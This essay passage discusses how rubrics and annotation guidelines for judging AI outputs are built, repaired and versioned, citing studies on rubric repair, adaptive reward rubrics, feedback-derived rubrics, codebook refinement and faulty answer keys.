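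A difference between two attempts doesn't show which is better. In the example, somebody has to infer from the request that the user wants totals that stay up to date. Hasanbeig and colleagues therefore checked the finished rubrics against a benchmark with reference workbooks, which they assume experts had constructed and checked. On 259 tasks, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the outputs that were wrong according to the reference, compared with 42.6% for rubrics the same model wrote from the task and the original workbook alone. But this gain came from the first draft, which the model wrote after seeing how the reference differed from the original workbook. Unrepaired drafts did about as well as the final versions.

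A second experiment was a better test of comparing attempts because it used attempts from three different models. It led to repairs in 29 rubrics, 20 of which the process had accepted when it looked at only one model's attempt. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. Comparing attempts can't reveal such a mistake because the attempts don't differ on it.

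### Replacing criteria that every output meets

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, change the rubric during training, when it serves as the reward (as in the rubric training described in the previous section). Their model writes eight video scripts for each request, and a judging model scores them against a rubric. The training algorithm uses only how each script's reward $r_i$ compares with the rest of its group:

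$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the only criterion is good dialogue, and four of eight scripts get half marks while the other four get full marks. The rewards are 0.5 and 1, and the values of $\hat{A}_i$ are about −1 and 1. Now add an equally weighted criterion that all the scripts meet, such as including every character the user asked for. The rewards become 0.75 and 1, but the values of $\hat{A}_i$ are still about −1 and 1, so the new criterion has no effect on training.

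RARE replaces up to three such criteria at a time and keeps the others. A language model compares the eight scripts and writes new criteria about the remaining differences in quality. In one group, every script contained all the elements the user requested. The replacement criterion was whether the plot explained the events. One script got full marks because its ending accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

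To check that the models weren't just producing scripts that fit a changing rubric, Tian and colleagues scored them on 596 new requests using 12 measures that never changed. The best version of RARE, which wrote its replacement criteria about flaws in the scripts, averaged 75.8 out of 100, compared with 72.0 for training with a fixed rubric for each request. The same language model wrote the replacement criteria and gave the final scores, so its preferences could have influenced both. A blind comparison instead used five doctoral students in computer science as judges. Of 60 pairs of scripts, the majority preferred RARE's script in 38 and the other in 13, and the remaining nine were ties or had no majority.

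A criterion can be essential even if every output meets it. If all eight painkiller answers stay within the maximum dose, RARE could replace the criterion that requires this, and training would no longer penalise an answer that exceeded it. Tian and colleagues found that their scripts largely still met the earlier requirements, but a developer might not want to rely on this for doses. Hasanbeig and colleagues avoid the problem by reviewing a criterion that always gets the same verdict, rather than deleting it for that reason alone.

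### Learning a rubric from past judgements

A team may already have a record of its experts' judgements but no written standard. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to recover the standard from comments reviewers wrote beside particular passages. A language model drafts a rubric from the comments, then uses it to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage. Another model scores the predictions, and the rubric is revised to try to fix the errors. This repeats for ten rounds.

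The rubric for comments on research proposals grew from five items to nine. One new item covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. The process can also identify praise, such as praise for well-formulated limitations.

Yoshida and colleagues kept 20% of the documents for a final test. Across nine tasks, the match between predicted and actual comments averaged 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 with the revised one. The improvement on new documents suggests that the rubrics did more than summarise the training comments. In the six tasks that had a reference rubric, the revised rubric covered more of the reference on average than the first draft did, but also included slightly more that didn't belong.

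The evidence is weaker for real reviewers. In seven of the nine tasks, language models had written the comments from existing rubrics, so the comments already followed a consistent rubric. With real comments on research proposals, the score rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, and scores without a rubric varied by about half a point between runs. Testing a rubric on new documents also can't show that the reviewer was right, since a rubric that includes her bad habits will predict her comments better than one that leaves them out.

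Inverse Constitutional AI, which Yoshida and colleagues cite as a related method from 2025, starts from preference labels. It compresses them into a short list of written principles and tests whether a model can reconstruct the labels from that list. Successful reconstruction shows only that the principles describe the labels well. The developer can then read the principles to see what the labels seem to reward. For instance, if annotators had preferred confident answers about painkillers, the principles might include "prefer the answer that sounds more certain", which the developer could reject.

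### Answering questions without the transcripts

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested how much experts can settle without looking at individual cases. (A different group measured the ambiguity of rules.) Two experts had spent six months developing a codebook, a guideline for labelling the strategies tutors use in conversations with students. They met weekly to label transcripts, discuss disagreements and revise the codebook.

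The researchers went back to the earliest version of the codebook and had six language models apply it to 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen. To find utterances where the models disagreed, they calculated the entropy of each utterance's six labels and divided it by the maximum possible. The result is 0.39 when three models choose one label and three choose another, and 1 when all six choose different labels.

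In one version of the method, a language model turned these disagreements into general questions, six for each label. Experts answered them without seeing the transcripts or the models' labels, and a model rewrote the codebook using their answers. In another version, experts labelled the disputed utterances and explained their reasons. The researchers then measured how often the labels from language models following each codebook matched the experts' labels. The codebook from six months of meetings reached 57.8%. The best codebook based on answers to the questions reached 60.5%, and the one based on labelled cases reached 64.9%.

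Experts can therefore resolve at least some ambiguities in general terms, but they did better when they saw real cases. The questions also depended on the data, since models had labelled thousands of utterances to find out what needed asking, and the experts already knew the task. The results apply to codebooks that language models use, and the text that came out of six months of discussion may work better for the people who took part in it. The 60.5% was also the best of several settings, so the small advantage over that text may be partly luck.

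### When the answer key is wrong

Fixing a standard early prevents the outputs from influencing it, but the standard can still be wrong. The benchmark in Hasanbeig and colleagues' experiments shows two ways this can happen.

Its checker compares a workbook with the reference, cell by cell. To pass, an output must match the reference in every cell the task required it to change and leave at least 99.8% of the other cells unchanged. For one task, the model had to find typed-in numbers that should have been formulas. It replaced 0.053 with a link to another cell that contained the same value. This seems to be what the user wanted, but the checker counted it as an unwanted change and failed the output. Whoever wrote the checker hadn't allowed for a correct change that was missing from the reference.

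References were also faulty in 11 of the 19 repaired tasks described above, according to the AI reviewers. The sample contained only tasks where attempts by different models had led to a repair, so this rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The finding still suggests that disagreement with several models is a good reason to check a reference again. But the models sometimes share a mistake, so a project can't simply accept their answer.

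Test suites for computer programs have similar gaps. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite EvalPlus, a 2023 project that used 80 times as many tests as an existing benchmark. The additional tests caught incorrect programs that had previously passed, and they changed the ranking of the models.

### Does the standard go in a circle?

The findings on criteria drift suggest an argument against any standard that people develop while judging:

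1. To decide which outputs are good, a judge needs a standard.
2. To work out what her standard requires, she needs to see outputs.
3. Which outputs she sees affects the standard that she ends up with.
4. If she then judges the same outputs by that standard, a favourable verdict may only show that she has adapted to them.

The second step is too strong as a general claim, because the dietitians could state many of their requirements in advance. The step is plausible for the rest of a standard, such as whether "Nike" counts as a hashtag. Both studies of drift provide decent support for the third step.

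The fourth step doesn't hold for every criterion. Suppose an annotator thinks of cold remedies because one of the painkiller answers mentions them. She then checks the leaflet, which warns against taking them with the painkiller. The answer gave her the idea, but her reason for accepting it is the leaflet, which would contain the same warning if she had never read the answer. The circularity is a problem only when the outputs, or her reaction to them, are the sole support for a criterion.

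This suggests basing the standard on results wherever possible. Anyone can change a sales figure and see whether the total changes, whatever gave them the idea for the test. But a reference result can be wrong, as in the faulty workbooks, and much of what people value in a video script may have no result to check.

When there are no more results to check against, a judge can revise her rules and her verdicts in light of each other, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. If an output seems good but breaks the rule about proper nouns, she can relax the rule or decide that the output wasn't so good after all. She continues until her rules and verdicts agree. This reasonably describes how people improve their standards, and it explains why changing a rule after seeing a case isn't always a mistake.

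But a judge can easily make her rules and verdicts agree by lowering the standard. The two participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have got used to a model that couldn't follow it. Either way, their new rule would fit their new verdicts. As with rewards inferred from behaviour, several combinations of rules and verdicts fit equally well, so the fit alone doesn't show which is right. The judge needs at least some verdicts that she won't change just because the model keeps falling short.

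A project can also give someone authority in Coyne's sense, a right to settle the matter. A judge, for example, sees the case before she rules on what the law requires, and her ruling still counts. Shankar and colleagues quote the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who wanted judges to admit, when they decide a case, that "it's a start, and I'll keep thinking". Authority settles whose reading of "hashtag" applies, but it can't make a false statement about a dose true. The criteria of the person who decides may also drift as she works, so she needs to date her decisions and give reasons for them, as anyone else would.

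The replies therefore suit different parts of a standard. The maximum dose of a painkiller can come from the leaflet, but someone with the right to decide has to choose how much inconvenience to accept for safety.

### Versions, relabelling and held-out cases

A project that expects its standard to change can limit the damage by recording the changes. Experts can write down their criteria before they see any outputs, as Szymanski and colleagues recommend, so that later changes are visible. Each new version of the guideline needs a number, a date and a reason for the change, and each label needs the number of the version the annotator used.

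Without these numbers, labels made under different standards can cancel each other out. Suppose annotators compare the two painkiller answers 100 times under a guideline that puts convenience first, and always choose the one that gives a figure. The guideline is then revised to put safety first, and in 100 more comparisons they always choose the one that asks about other medicines. A reward model trained on all 200 labels will give both answers the same score, which is wrong under either version of the guideline.

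The remedy is to relabel the old comparisons that the change affects. Shankar and colleagues point to teachers, who regrade earlier work when they change a marking scheme. A project rarely has to redo every label. For example, a new rule about medicines shouldn't change any labels about wine stains. But the project has to find the affected comparisons, which is easier if annotators recorded their reasons. Annotators also need permission to contradict their earlier labels, or they may behave like the participant who gave bad grades to stay consistent.

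Relabelling makes the data consistent, but it doesn't address the fourth step of the argument. For that, a project needs outputs that weren't used to develop the standard. It can set some aside at the start, keep everyone from looking at them, and have people judge them once the guideline is final, ideally people who didn't help write it. Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that the repairs based on three models lack such a test, because they graded the same outputs they had used to make the repairs.

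A larger set of held-out cases can reveal rarer gaps in the guideline. If a gap affects 3% of cases, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them ($1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$), although the judges still have to notice it. A gap that affects one case in a thousand would probably not show up in a sample of that size. The estimate holds only if future outputs resemble the sample. A new model may make new kinds of mistakes, and the project would then need another sample from that model.

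If judging the held-out cases leads to another change in the guideline, those cases have become part of the data that shaped it, and the new version needs a fresh set.
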